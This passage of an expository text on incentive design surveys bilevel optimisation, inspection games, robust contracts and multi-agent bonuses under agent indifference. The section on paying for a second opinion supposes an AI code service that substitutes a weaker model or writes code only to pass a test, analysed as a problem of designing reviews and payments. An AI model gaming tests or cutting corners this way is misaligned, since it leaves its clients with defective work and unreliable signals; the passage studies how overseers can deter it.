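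*On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (Beck, Bienstock and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the tolerance changes the design completely. The overseer chooses two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 1 and 10. The agent's choices include *b*₁, between 0 and *x*₁, and *b*₂, between −*x*₂ and *x*₂. The overseer gets *x*₁ − 2*b*₁ + *b*₂. The agent incurs a penalty of *w* times the total amount by which *b*₁ and *b*₂ fall short of *x*₁ and *x*₂.

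The weight *w* is the last of the agent's *n* remaining variables. The first and last of these add up to 1/2, and each is at least the square of the one before. If *w* were zero, the earlier variables would also have to be zero, and the first and last could not add up to 1/2. So *w* can't be zero, and the agent's only best reply is to set *b*₁ = *x*₁ and *b*₂ = *x*₂. The overseer gets *x*₂ − *x*₁, which is 9 when she chooses *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 10.

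Repeated squaring makes *w* very small. With *n* = 6 it can be as low as about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ accepts *w* = 0. The penalty then disappears and the agent seems indifferent about *b*₁ and *b*₂.

| Model of the agent | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Overseer's forecast | Her payoff if he replies exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| With tolerance, optimistic | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
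| With tolerance, pessimistic | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

The tolerance moves the optimist's *x*₁ from the bottom of its range to the top, and the pessimist's *x*₂ from the top to the bottom. A more accurate solver doesn't remove the problem, which still occurs at a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁶ when *n* = 7. Widening the ranges for *x*₁ and *x*₂ can make the errors arbitrarily large.

This tolerance applies to the agent's constraints, whereas δ applies to his payoff. But the exact design was already fragile with respect to payoff, because it relied on an incentive of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per unit. If a real agent would ignore an incentive that small, it is a mistake to choose the exact solution over the pessimist's cautious design.

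For linear problems, however, Beck and colleagues show that under mild conditions any nearly feasible answer lies close to an exactly feasible one, at a distance proportional to the tolerance. The result applies only when the scheme affects what the agent can do but not how much he gains from each option, so it doesn't cover an inspection rate.

### Weighted averages and random choice

The optimist and the pessimist each act as though they knew how the agent will break a tie. Salas and Svensson (2020), in *Existence of solutions for deterministic bilevel games under a general Bayesian approach*, observe that in many applications the agent is neither cooperative nor adversarial. Some models therefore score a scheme by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, with weight λ on the best. Salas and Svensson study a "neutral" overseer, who knows nothing about how the agent chooses and treats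 all the agent's best replies as equally likely.

In the inspection game, neither idea gives the inspector a best scheme.

| Assumption about a tie | Her payoff at 10% | Her best rate |
|---|---|---|
| He complies | −0.1 | 10% |
| Weight of 0.9 on compliance | −1.05 | none |
| Compliance and cheating equally likely | −4.85 | none |
| He cheats | −9.6 | none |

Unless she is certain that he will comply at 10%, she prefers a slightly higher rate, and there is no lowest rate above 10%. The same is true in every generic game whose best scheme is mixed. H equals L in these games, so a weighted or random rule can't change the value. Only the optimist's scheme could attain that value, and it falls short if the rule puts any positive weight on the harmful reply.

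An assumption between the two extremes is more useful when the overseer can't break the tie. If the indifferent translator is careful with probability *c*, checking every page gives his client 3 + 6*c*, and checking nothing gives her 5. She should check every page when *c* is above one third, so she doesn't need to know *c* exactly.

A neutral client would set *c* at one half and check every page. But this number depends on how she lists the translator's options. If he can be careless in three ways, all equally good for him and equally bad for her, then treating his four options as equally likely reduces *c* to one quarter, and she checks nothing. His motives are the same in both cases, so ignorance about how an agent breaks ties doesn't by itself determine the odds.

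### Beliefs that depend on the scheme

In a more general model, the overseer believes that the agent's choice among his best replies to each scheme follows some probability distribution, and she chooses the scheme that maximises her expected payoff. Salas and Svensson credit this model to a 1996 paper by Mallozzi and Morgan, *Hierarchical Systems with Weighted Reaction Set*. Optimism, pessimism, weighted averages and neutrality are all special cases.

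Salas and Svensson prove that a best scheme exists if the set of schemes is compact, the overseer's payoff is continuous and her belief about the reply varies continuously with the scheme. The last condition means that a small change in the scheme has only a small effect on the expected value of any continuous function of the reply. The inspector's belief can't meet this condition, because the inspectee is certain to cheat just below 10% and certain to comply just above it.

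The condition does hold for a neutral overseer in linear problems where the scheme limits what the agent can do without changing how he ranks his options. One example is the client who limits her contractor's hours. If she treats all ways of dividing *x* hours between his two tasks as equally likely, she expects 1.5*x*, minus her administrative cost of *x*²/10. She therefore allows 7.5 hours, halfway between the pessimist's 5 and the optimist's 10, and expects a net payoff of 5.625.

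The neutral scheme need not lie between the other two. In an example from Salas, the overseer chooses *x* from 0 to 10, which determines the range her cost can fall in.

| *x* | Lowest cost | Average cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

The optimist chooses 8 and the pessimist chooses 0, but the neutral overseer chooses 10. An overseer who can't decide between optimism and pessimism therefore can't assume that a scheme halfway between the optimist's and the pessimist's is a sensible compromise.

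A neutral belief can jump even when the agent's options vary smoothly. Salas and Svensson describe an agent who is indifferent among all pairs of numbers *y*₁ and *y*₂ between 0 and 1 for which *y*₁ is at most *x* times *y*₂. If *x* is positive, these pairs form a triangle, and the average *y*₂ is 2/3. At *x* = 0, the triangle collapses to a line and the average drops to 1/2. An overseer whose payoff is *y*₂ − *x* would want the smallest positive *x*, which doesn't exist.

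The assumption about how an indifferent agent chooses doesn't matter when the agent has only one best reply to the optimistic scheme, because that scheme is then best under every such assumption. Salas and Svensson found this to be true of most of the standard test problems they tried. In one exception, the overseer's lowest cost was −13 under optimism and about −9.5 under neutrality.

### Beliefs about mistakes

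A belief can vary continuously even in the inspection game if it covers near-best replies as well as exact best replies. Salas and Svensson prove that a best scheme then exists under fairly general conditions if the agent's choices form a continuous range.

To apply this to the inspectee, suppose he chooses a probability of cheating, and every probability that keeps his expected payoff within 0.1 of the best he can get is equally likely. The inspector's best inspection rate is then about 32%. He cheats about 2% of the time on average, and her expected payoff is about −0.51. This rate is lower than the 41% she needs when planning for the worst such inspectee, but she now has to be right about how his mistakes are distributed as well as how large they can be.

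Quantal response models, which Gan and colleagues mention as the main alternative to worst-case planning, assume that the agent may choose any action but chooses better ones more often, so they set no limit on his mistakes. In the common logit version, the odds of cheating against compliance fall by a constant factor for each unit the agent loses by cheating. Suppose the odds are even at a tie and fall by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, for every 0.1 that the inspectee would lose. At an inspection rate of 11%, he still cheats 27% of the time, and the inspector gets −2.65. Her best rate is about 17%, where he cheats about once in a thousand times and she gets −0.18.

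If he were half as sensitive, so that a loss of 0.2 reduced the odds by the same factor, her best rate would be about 22%. She can't derive his sensitivity from his payoffs, so she needs evidence of how he or agents like him have chosen.

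## Paying the agent and paying for inspection

The inspector in the earlier examples gave up little to create a margin, because the inspectee bore the penalty for cheating. An employer who wants effort has to pay for it out of her own profit, and any margin costs her more. Contract theory studies how she should set the payments. Its standard assumption is the optimistic one (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, 2026).

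In the basic model, the agent chooses among actions that cost him different amounts, and he can always do nothing at no cost. The overseer can't see his action, only an outcome, such as a sale or a failed test, whose probability depends on it. A contract sets what she pays him for each outcome. No payment can be negative, a condition called limited liability. Without it, she could sell him the project for a fixed fee and let him keep whatever it earned, which would give him every reason to work but also leave him with all the losses.

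Dütting and colleagues use an example with three actions and three outcomes, which are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the overseer.

| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate effort | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Full effort | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 |

The overseer's best contract pays 3 for the outcome worth 7 and nothing for the others. The agent then gets 5/6 × 3 − 2 = 1/2 from full effort and 1/2 × 3 − 1 = 1/2 from moderate effort, so he is indifferent between them. The overseer keeps 3.5 on average if the agent makes full effort and 2.5 if the agent makes moderate effort.

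### Why the cheapest contract leaves a tie

The overseer finds the cheapest contract for a given action by minimising her expected payment subject to incentive constraints, which require the action to be at least as good for the agent as each alternative. The expected payment and the constraints are linear in the payments, so she can solve one linear program for each action and then pick the action that gives her the highest expected payoff after paying the agent.

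The cheapest contract that gets the agent to take a costly action leaves a tie, meaning that some alternative is exactly as good for him. If he strictly preferred the intended action, the overseer could slightly reduce one of the payments he hopes to receive without changing his choice, so the contract would not be the cheapest. She can keep cutting until there is a tie or until she pays nothing, and an agent who is paid nothing chooses a free action. In the random games that Bulinski and colleagues studied, by contrast, the best scheme was sometimes pure and free of ties.

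If the overseer raises the payment in the example from 3 to 3 + *x*, full effort becomes better for the agent than moderate effort by *x*/3, and her expected payment rises by 5*x*/6. Each unit of this advantage therefore costs her 2.5. To protect herself against errors of up to 0.1, she sets the payment at 3.3 and keeps 3.25 in expectation.

When the principal pays for only one outcome, the price of a unit of margin is *q*/(*q* − *q*′), where *q* is the probability of that outcome under the intended action and *q*′ is its probability under the closest rival. The price is high when the rival produces the outcome almost as often, because the agent would then receive most of any increase in pay whichever action he chose.

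Dütting and colleagues justify the optimistic assumption by arguing that a small change in the payments would make the agent strictly prefer the intended action. But such a change does not always exist. They report Hermalin and Katz's 1991 result that an action is a best reply to some contract exactly when no mixture of the other actions gives the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. If a mixture gives the same probabilities at the same average cost, the action can tie for best but never be the only best reply.

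Ties of this kind made H and L differ in the security games, but they do no harm in the best contract here. When the intended action is a best reply, so is every action in the mixture, and the overseer's average payoff across the mixture equals her payoff from the intended action. If one of those actions gave her less, another would have to give her more. She could then do better than the best contract by hoping for that other action, which is impossible, so every action in the mixture gives her the same payoff.

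This argument holds only if the overseer can base a payment on every outcome she cares about. Suppose two ways of writing a program take the programmer the same effort and pass the client's tests equally often, but one leaves a security hole. No payment based on the tests can make him prefer the safe way, so the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions again give different values. The client needs another source of information, which she may have to pay for.

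### Paying for a second opinion

*Clause for Concern* (Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) studies an overseer who sees a free signal about the agent's work and can pay for a closer look. In the motivating example, a firm buys code from an AI service that can save money by using a weaker model. The firm can compile the code at almost no cost, or hire a programmer to review it.

One example has three actions, whose probabilities fit a story about writing code. Action 1 is a quick attempt, action 2 is code written only to pass the test, and action 3 is careful work.

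| | Chance of passing the free test | Chance of passing a review | Cost to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1: quick attempt | 50% | 60% | 0 |
| Action 2: writing to the test | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Action 3: careful work | 60% | 60% | 1 |

A review costs the overseer 1, and its result doesn't depend on the result of the test. The test alone can't distinguish careful work from writing to the test, and a review alone can't distinguish careful work from a quick attempt.

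The overseer can therefore review all code that passes the test and pay only for code that also passes the review. The probability of passing both is 0.36 for careful work, 0.30 for a quick attempt and 0.24 for writing to the test. If she pays *t*, the agent expects 0.36*t* − 1 from careful work and 0.30*t* from a quick attempt. Careful work is at least as good for the agent only if 0.06*t* is at least 1, so the lowest payment that works is 16 2/3.

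Her expected payment is 0.36 × 16 2/3 = 6. Reviewing 60% of the code costs her another 0.6, so careful work costs her 6.6 in total. Garbuz and colleagues confirm by computer that no contract with a fixed inspection policy is cheaper.

The agent expects 5 from careful work, 5 from a quick attempt and 4 from writing to the test. If he makes the quick attempt, half of his code passes the test. The overseer therefore spends 0.5 on reviews and 0.3 × 16 2/3 = 5 on payments, a total of 5.5, without getting any effort.

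She can break the tie by paying more, but this is expensive. Each extra unit of payment costs her 0.36 on average and adds only 0.06 to the margin, so a unit of margin costs 0.36/0.06 = 6. For a margin of 0.1, she has to raise the payment to 18 1/3, which brings her total cost to 7.2. She would pay five sixths of the added cost even if the agent made the quick attempt.

No other payment scheme gives her the same margin for less under this inspection policy. A margin of δ changes the incentive constraints in the same way as raising the cost of careful work from 1 to 1 + δ, so the lowest expected payment rises from 6 to 6(1 + δ). She pays 6 per unit of margin, while the inspector in the earlier game gave up only 0.1.

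### Inspecting less and paying more

The overseer can commit to reviewing only some of the code that passes the test. If she halves the probability of a review and doubles the payment for passing one, the agent's expected payment for each action stays the same. He therefore has no reason to change his behaviour, and she spends half as much on reviews.

| Chance of a review after a passed test | Payment for passing the review | Total expected cost |
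|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.67 | 6.6 |
| 1/2 | 33.33 | 6.3 |
| 1/10 | 166.67 | 6.06 |
| 1/100 | 1,666.67 | 6.006 |

The total approaches 6 but never reaches it. If she stopped reviewing altogether, the agent could write to the test at no cost and pass as often as he would with careful work.

Garbuz and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Suppose a contract includes a costly inspection with probability *p*. The overseer can lower this probability to *p*′, multiply every payment that follows an inspection by *p*/*p*′, and multiply the payment without one by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*′). The agent's expected payment from each action stays the same, and the overseer saves the cost of the inspections she no longer makes. So no contract that uses costly inspections can be the best. A best contract exists only if she could do as well without costly inspections as she could if all inspections were free.

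The proof uses the optimistic assumption throughout, so this problem isn't caused by how the agent breaks ties. A designer who makes the pessimistic assumption faces this problem as well as the one caused by tie-breaking.

| Inspection | Cost she can reach or approach | Best contract if ties go her way | Best contract if ties go against her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 6.6 | yes | no |
| Random, with unlimited payments | 6 | no | no |

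With fixed inspection, the pessimist has no best contract, because she wants the smallest payment above 16 2/3 and there isn't one. If she insists on a margin of 0.1, she has a best contract, at a cost of 7.2. With random inspection, she has no best contract even with that margin, because she can always lower her cost by inspecting less and paying more. Her cost falls toward 6.6 without reaching it.

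The earlier inspector couldn't do this because the penalty for cheating was fixed and she chose only a probability between 0 and 1. Here the payments have no upper limit, so the set of contracts is not compact, and the existence theorem for optimists requires a compact set.

Garbuz and colleagues point out that contracts close to the limit are impractical. In the last row of the table of review rates, careful work earns 1,666.67 with probability 0.36% and otherwise nothing. Such payments eventually exceed any budget as contracts approach the limit, and even a slightly risk-averse agent would refuse them.

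### Rules that restore a best contract

The simplest remedy is a cap on payments. If the overseer can't pay more than 50, her best contract reviews one in six passing programs and pays 50 for a good review, nothing for a bad one and 6 if there is no review, for a total cost of 6.1. Garbuz and colleagues study two other rules and prove that either one guarantees that a best contract exists under the optimistic assumption.

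Under the first rule, a review can only lower the agent's pay. This suits reviews that look for faults. In the example, the overseer pays 13 1/3 for code that passes the test, or nothing if a review finds it bad. She has to review 62.5% of the code that passes, and her total cost is 6.375. She can't review less and make up for it with a larger reward for a good review, because that reward can't exceed the payment for unreviewed code. If she raised both, the agent would also earn more from the quick attempt.

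Under the second rule, the overseer commits to the payments but not to how often she inspects. She will then inspect at random only if she is herself indifferent about inspecting, so the payment for unreviewed code must equal the cost of a review plus the average payment after one. In the example, she pays about 10.52 for unreviewed code, 15.87 after a good review and nothing after a bad one. Careful work passes 60% of reviews, so reviewing it costs her 1 + 0.6 × 15.87 on average, also about 10.52. She reviews 52.5% of the code that passes the test, and her total cost is 6.315.

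| Rule | Chance of a review after a passed test | Pay without a review | Pay after a good review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every pass | 100% | none needed | 16.67 | 6.6 |
| No payment above 50 | 16.7% | 6 | 50 | 6.1 |
| A review can only lower pay | 62.5% | 13.33 | 13.33 | 6.375 |
| No commitment to a review rate | 52.5% | 10.52 | 15.87 | 6.315 |

These rules stop the overseer from endlessly inspecting less and paying more, but they don't break the agent's tie. In each of the last three rows, all three actions bring him exactly 5, so the overseer still relies on his goodwill to choose the one she wants. He now has two alternatives that are just as good for him, instead of one. If a review can only lower pay and she wants a margin of 0.1, she has to raise both positive payments by a tenth, bringing her cost to 6.975.

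The contract without commitment also depends on how much passing code the agent expects the overseer to review. If he expects her to review slightly less than 52.5% of it, he does better by writing to the test. If he expects slightly more, the average payment for passing the test falls, and he does better with a quick attempt. Careful work is a best reply only if he expects exactly 52.5%, and the overseer's own payoffs give her no reason to keep to that rate.

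Garbuz and colleagues prove that a best contract also exists when both rules apply at once. In this example, however, random reviews no longer help. If the overseer is indifferent about reviewing and can't pay more after a good review than without one, the payments after good and bad reviews can differ by at most 2.5. But to deter writing to the test, they have to differ by at least 8 1/3, even if she reviews every pass. So she goes back to reviewing with certainty, where she doesn't have to be indifferent, and pays 6.6.

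### A share of the output

A linear contract gives the agent a fixed share α of the outcome's value. In the example from Dütting and colleagues, the best contract gives the overseer 3.5, and the best linear contract gives her 3. She can get this with a share of 1/4, which makes moderate effort a best reply, or 1/2, which makes full effort a best reply.

An optimistic overseer finds the two shares equally good, but one who doubts the agent's goodwill prefers 1/2. At 1/4 the agent is indifferent between moderate effort and none, so she could get nothing. At 1/2 he is indifferent between full and moderate effort, so she gets at least 2. She can make either share safe by raising it by 0.01, which leaves her with 2.96 at the lower share or 2.94 at the higher one.

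Dütting and colleagues describe a higher share as the "safe" direction. As the share rises, the agent moves to actions that produce more, so an overseer who pays slightly too much loses only the excess, while paying slightly too little can make her payoff drop suddenly. General contracts also have a safe direction, but it differs between contracts.

This difference matters to an overseer who has to find a good contract by trial and error. Dütting and colleagues report results by Zhu and colleagues (2023) on how much she loses in total over *S* rounds compared with using the best fixed contract from the start. The smallest achievable loss grows roughly as *S*^(2/3) with linear contracts, but almost in proportion to *S* with general contracts when there are many possible outcomes.

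### When some of the agent's options are unknown

In 2015, the economist Gabriel Carroll offered another reason to use linear contracts. His overseer knows only some of the agent's possible actions and wants the highest payoff she can guarantee whatever the unknown actions are. Carroll proved that a linear contract is best for her among contracts without randomisation. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) explains that a linear contract ties the overseer's payoff to the agent's. If the agent receives a share α of the output, she keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit he receives, so an unknown action that raises his pay also raises her profit.

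Suppose she knows only one productive action, which yields 1 on average and costs the agent 1/4. With a share of one half, he can earn 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 by choosing it. He will switch to an unknown action only if it brings him at least 1/4. Such an action must produce at least 1/2, so she keeps at least 1/4. In general, if the known action produces *R* at a cost of *c*, a share α guarantees her

(1 − α)(*R* − *c*/α)

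which is highest at α = √(*c*/*R*) and then equals (√*R* − √*c*)².

Carroll assumed that an indifferent agent chooses the action the overseer prefers, but the assumption doesn't change her guarantee in this example. If the unknown action is free and produces exactly 1/2, the agent is indifferent, and under Carroll's assumption it chooses the known action, which gives the overseer 1/2. But if the unknown action produces 0.501, the agent strictly prefers it, and the overseer gets 0.2505. An overseer who guards against all unknown actions has to allow for ones that the agent only slightly prefers, so her guarantee is 1/4 however the agent breaks ties.

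Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, study an overseer who can also randomise, drawing the share at random and telling the agent the result before he acts. They define her value under the optimistic assumption and under the pessimistic one, and prove that the two values are equal whenever the best contract actually randomises.

In the best randomised contract, the agent's share of output is drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit α*, and the probability that it is at most α is ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α*). When the known action produces 1 and costs 1/4, α* is about 0.62. The overseer's guarantee is 1 − α*, or about 0.38, compared with 0.25 without randomising. The ratio of the two guarantees grows without bound as the cost of the known action approaches what it produces.

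Ties no longer matter because two actions that produce different amounts can tie at only one share under a linear contract, and the overseer has zero probability of drawing that share. The form of the distribution also makes her expected payoff proportional to what the agent earns at the highest share, α*. He earns the same amount from every action tied for best, so her expected payoff doesn't depend on which one he would choose.

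The guarantee holds only if the agent's unknown options are fixed before the share is drawn. If an adversary could choose them after seeing the share, randomising would not help.

Peng and Tang treat separately the case where α* is zero, which can occur when the known actions include a productive one that costs the agent nothing. The best contract then pays nothing, so the agent is indifferent among all free actions, including doing nothing. Peng and Tang prove that the overseer gets her value from this contract only under the optimistic assumption. Under the pessimistic assumption, she can still get close to that value by offering a tiny share α. If the free action produces *R*, the agent can earn at least α*R*, so whatever he chooses must produce at least *R*, and she keeps at least (1 − α)*R*. She therefore loses almost nothing under the pessimistic assumption, but she has no best contract.

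### Contracts for near-best replies

Carroll's overseer doesn't know everything the agent can do, but she assumes he will choose the option that is best for him. In *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025) instead assume that the overseer knows all the agent's possible actions, but that he may take any action whose payoff is within δ of his best.

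Some of the agent's errors may be smaller if the agent is software. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, suggest that programmed AI agents might be "hyper-rational" in a way that people are not. An overseer could then plan for a smaller δ, but she would still have to allow for her own mistakes about the agent's costs.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues define near-best replies with the same strict inequality that Gan and colleagues used for Stackelberg games, so a best robust contract always exists. They scale rewards and costs to lie between 0 and 1. Let OPT be the overseer's payoff from the best contract under the optimistic assumption, and let OPT(δ) be the most she can guarantee against near-best replies. They prove that

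OPT(δ) ≥ OPT − 2√δ + δ

The proof starts from the optimistic contract and adds to each payment a fraction √δ of what the overseer would have kept from that outcome, which gives the agent a small stake in her profit. If an action would have given her *D* less than the intended action under the old contract, the agent now loses at least √δ × *D* by choosing it. He loses less than δ by choosing a near-best reply, so *D* must be less than √δ for any such reply. The overseer also gives up a fraction √δ of her profit, and her two losses together are at most 2√δ − δ.

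Suppose the overseer in the three-outcome example wants protection against errors of 0.1. Dividing all amounts by 7, the largest reward, gives a δ of about 0.014. The formula then guarantees her 1.93 in the original units, but the contract built in the proof gives her about 3.08. The best robust contract, which pays 3.3 for the outcome worth 7, gives her 3.25.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that the bound can't be improved in general. In their hardest case, every action is free to the agent, and the actions' average outputs rise in many small steps to 1. An optimist pays nothing and expects 1. If the agent may choose any action within δ of its best payoff, an overseer who pays it a share α of the output has to allow for any output above 1 − δ/α, so she can count on keeping only about (1 − α)(1 − δ/α). This is highest at α = √δ, where it equals (1 − √δ)². With δ = 0.01, she pays a tenth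 of the output, may get only about nine tenths of the possible output, and keeps about 0.81, almost a fifth less than the optimist expects.

OPT(δ) also has an upper limit of SW − δ, or zero if that is negative, where SW is the largest total surplus (average reward minus cost) that any action creates. To earn anything, the overseer has to make opting out at least δ worse for the agent than his best action. He therefore gets at least δ, and she gets at most SW − δ.

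Together, these results show that contracts are better behaved than general Stackelberg games. As δ approaches zero, OPT(δ) approaches OPT, so pessimism about exact ties never lowers the value of this kind of contract problem. OPT(δ) also changes continuously as δ grows, whereas in general games the guarantee of Gan and colleagues depended on the inducibility gap and could fall abruptly once δ reached it. In a contract, the overseer can always strengthen the agent's incentive to choose the right action by giving the agent a share of her profit.

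### Why a robust contract is easy to compute

A robust scheme is hard to compute because each of the agent's actions can be harmless for either of two reasons. It may leave him at least δ worse off, so that he won't choose it, or it may be good enough for the overseer that she doesn't mind if he does. With *n* actions, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign these reasons to the actions.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues avoid checking them all. Their algorithm first guesses the agent's best reply and the near-best reply that is worst for the overseer. Let *v* be the agent's payoff from the first and *u* the overseer's payoff from the second. For an action *a* with average reward *R*, cost *c* and expected payment *T*, the two ways of being harmless are

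*T* ≤ *c* + *v* − δ (the agent loses at least δ)

*T* ≤ *R* − *u* (the overseer gets at least *u*)

Both put an upper limit on the same expected payment, so the action only has to meet the looser one. The second is looser exactly when *R* − *c* is at least *u* + *v* − δ. The action creates a surplus of *R* − *c*, which doesn't depend on the contract, and *u* + *v* − δ is the same for every action.

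The algorithm can therefore rank the actions by surplus and choose a cutoff. Actions above the cutoff must leave the overseer with enough, and those below it must be unattractive to the agent. The cutoff has *n* + 1 possible positions, each of which gives an ordinary linear program. With *n*² pairs of guesses, the number of programs grows roughly as *n*³. Ten actions require 1,100 programs, compared with 102,400 if the algorithm tried every way of dividing the actions for every pair.

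The shortcut works because a payment only moves money from one party to the other, so the two parties' payoffs from an action add up to the same surplus under any contract. A single threshold therefore separates actions that bring the agent too little to tempt him from those that bring the overseer enough. In a general game, a change of scheme can help or hurt both parties at once, and a single threshold need not separate the actions.

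### Margins in learned contracts

The same extra payment appears in work on agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies contracts for tasks with many steps. The overseer sets payments using an estimate of the agent's Q-function, which gives the total future reward he can expect from each action in each situation. If the estimate is slightly wrong, a payment meant to leave him indifferent may be too small, and he will choose a different action.

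The remedy in that paper is "nudging", which means making the agent prefer the intended action by a fixed margin at each step. The overseer has to include the margin while computing the contracts and can't add it at the end, because a higher payment at a later step makes the earlier actions that lead there more attractive, which changes what she has to pay for other earlier actions.

*Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (2026) quantifies the loss from such a margin for linear contracts with an agent who can choose any combination of many actions. If his choices may fall short of the best by up to τ, the overseer can absorb the error by moving his share away from the one that would be best if he chose exactly. She loses on the order of τ/ε, where ε sets the accuracy of the search for the share. A more accurate search stays closer to the ideal share, and the same error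 in the agent's choices then causes a larger loss.

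## Several agents at once

An overseer with one agent only has to guess what he does when two actions suit him equally well. When there are several agents, each one's best action can depend on what the others do, so a scheme may allow more than one equilibrium, meaning a combination of actions in which no agent would gain by changing only his own. The overseer then has to assume which equilibrium will occur, even if no agent is indifferent. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024), a study of payments to teams, makes the optimistic assumption that the agents play the equilibrium that gives the overseer her highest expected payoff.

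### Two agents and one project

*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter 2003) gives a standard model of the problem. In a version with two agents, each has one task, and the project succeeds only if both agents complete their tasks. An agent who works bears a cost of 1 and always completes his task. An agent who shirks bears no cost and completes it half the time. The project therefore succeeds with probability 1 if both work, 1/2 if one does and 1/4 if neither does. The overseer sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays each agent a bonus if it does.

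Suppose each bonus is 2. An agent whose colleague works gets 2 − 1 = 1 from working and 2 × 1/2 = 1 from shirking, so he is willing to work. If his colleague shirks, he gets 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0 from working and 2 × 1/4 = 1/2 from shirking. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to work, and also for both to shirk.

A slightly larger bonus breaks the tie in the first case but leaves joint shirking in place. With bonuses of 3, for example, an agent's payoffs are:

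| | Colleague works | Colleague shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 2 | 0.5 |
| Agent shirks | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Each agent now strictly prefers to do whatever the other does.

To rule out joint shirking, the overseer has to give one agent a reason to work even if the other shirks. His effort then raises the probability of success by only 1/4, so his bonus must exceed 4. The other agent knows the first will work, so he needs only slightly more than 2. The total rises from 4 to just over 6. Splitting this total equally, at about 3 each, would still allow joint shirking. Equal and public bonuses would each have to exceed 4.

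If success is worth 10 to the overseer, an optimist expects 10 − 4 = 6 and a pessimist can get close to 10 − 6 = 4. If success is worth less than 8, the pessimist does better by paying nothing and accepting a one-in-four chance of success.

With one agent, H and L differed only when some action's largest margin was exactly zero, and a small change in payoffs removed the difference. Here the difference doesn't depend on such a coincidence. If effort cost 1.01 instead of 1, the required totals would be 4.04 and 6.06, and the gap would be slightly wider.

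### Why identical agents get different bonuses

Winter's 2024 lecture slides on the paper describe the general solution. Let *v*(*k*) be the bonus that leaves an agent indifferent when *k* of the others work. The cheapest scheme that makes effort the only equilibrium pays one agent *v*(0), so that he works whatever the others do. It pays the next *v*(1), because he can count on the first to work, the third *v*(2), and so on.

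With three agents, the pessimist pays bonuses of 8, 4 and 2, for a total of 14, while the optimist pays each agent 2. If ten agents all have to complete their tasks, the totals are 2,046 for the pessimist and 20 for the optimist. The pessimist's total is so much larger because one agent's effort is worth very little when the other nine shirk.

When the agents are identical, it doesn't matter to the overseer who gets the largest bonus, but even a tiny difference between them can determine who should. In one of Winter's examples, the three agents' costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and their bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004. Each bonus is the agent's cost multiplied by 8, 4 or 2, so the overseer pays least by applying the largest multiplier to the lowest cost.

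Winter proves that all the bonuses must differ if and only if there are increasing returns, meaning that each additional worker raises the probability of success by more than the one before. Suppose instead that returns are decreasing, and the project succeeds with probability 1/4, 3/4 or 1 when zero, one or two agents work. With a bonus just above 4, an agent prefers to work if his colleague works. He has an even stronger reason to work if his colleague shirks, since his effort then adds 1/2 to the probability of success instead of 1/4. Joint shirking is therefore not an equilibrium, and a pessimist pays almost the same as an optimist.

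### Keeping the bonuses private

The unequal scheme assumes that the agents know each other's bonuses. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2020), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, show that the overseer can pay less if she makes the offers privately.

In the two-agent example, suppose she offers the first agent a bonus of 4 or 2 with equal probability and tells only him which. If he is offered 4, he works whatever the second agent does, so the second agent knows that the first works at least half the time. Even if the first works only half the time, the second agent's effort raises the probability of success by an average of (1/2 + 1/4)/2 = 3/8, so a bonus of 8/3 is enough to make him work. Since the second agent works, the first also works when his bonus is 2. The expected total is 3 + 8/3, or about 5.67.

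The principal can save more by making both agents uncertain. Halac and colleagues propose a scheme in which she draws a whole number from 1 to *m*, gives it to an agent chosen at random and gives the other agent the next higher number. An agent can't tell whether his number is the lower one unless it is 1 or *m* + 1. An agent with number 1 gets a bonus of 4 and works whatever his colleague does. An agent with number 2 thinks his colleague is equally likely to have 1 or 3, so a bonus of 8/3 is enough to make him work. An agent with number 3 can then be sure that a colleague with number 2 will work, and the same reasoning continues up to number *m* + 1, for which a bonus of 2 is enough.

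The expected total is 16/3 + 2/(3*m*), which is 5.4 when *m* is 10. As *m* grows, the total approaches 16/3, about 5.33, but no scheme reaches that figure, so again there is no cheapest scheme. In the limit, almost every offer is 8/3, and the two agents get equal pay. Halac and colleagues prove that unequal pay for identical agents is then strictly worse for the overseer. If the agents' costs differ, she still gains from keeping their ranks uncertain as long as each cost is less than four times the other.

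An agent who gets 8/3 prefers to shirk if he thinks his colleague is more likely to shirk than to work, so the scheme works only if everyone trusts a chain of reasoning that may have many steps. The scheme also depends on secrecy. Halac and colleagues show that if agents can prove to each other what their contracts are, there is an equilibrium in which they all do so and the overseer does no better than with public bonuses.

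### Agents who can watch or consult each other

Other kinds of communication help the overseer. If the second agent chooses after seeing whether the first has worked, a bonus just above 2 makes him work only if the first did. The first agent would then reduce the probability of success from 1 to 1/4 by shirking, so a bonus just above 4/3 is enough to make him work. Winter's slides give the general result that such sequential schemes are cheaper.

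Winter also considers agents who can agree to change their plans together. With bonuses just above 2, each gets about 1/2 if both shirk and about 1 if both work. If they can talk, they have good reason to agree to work, and neither gains by breaking the agreement. An overseer who trusts them to reach this agreement needs to pay only the optimist's total.

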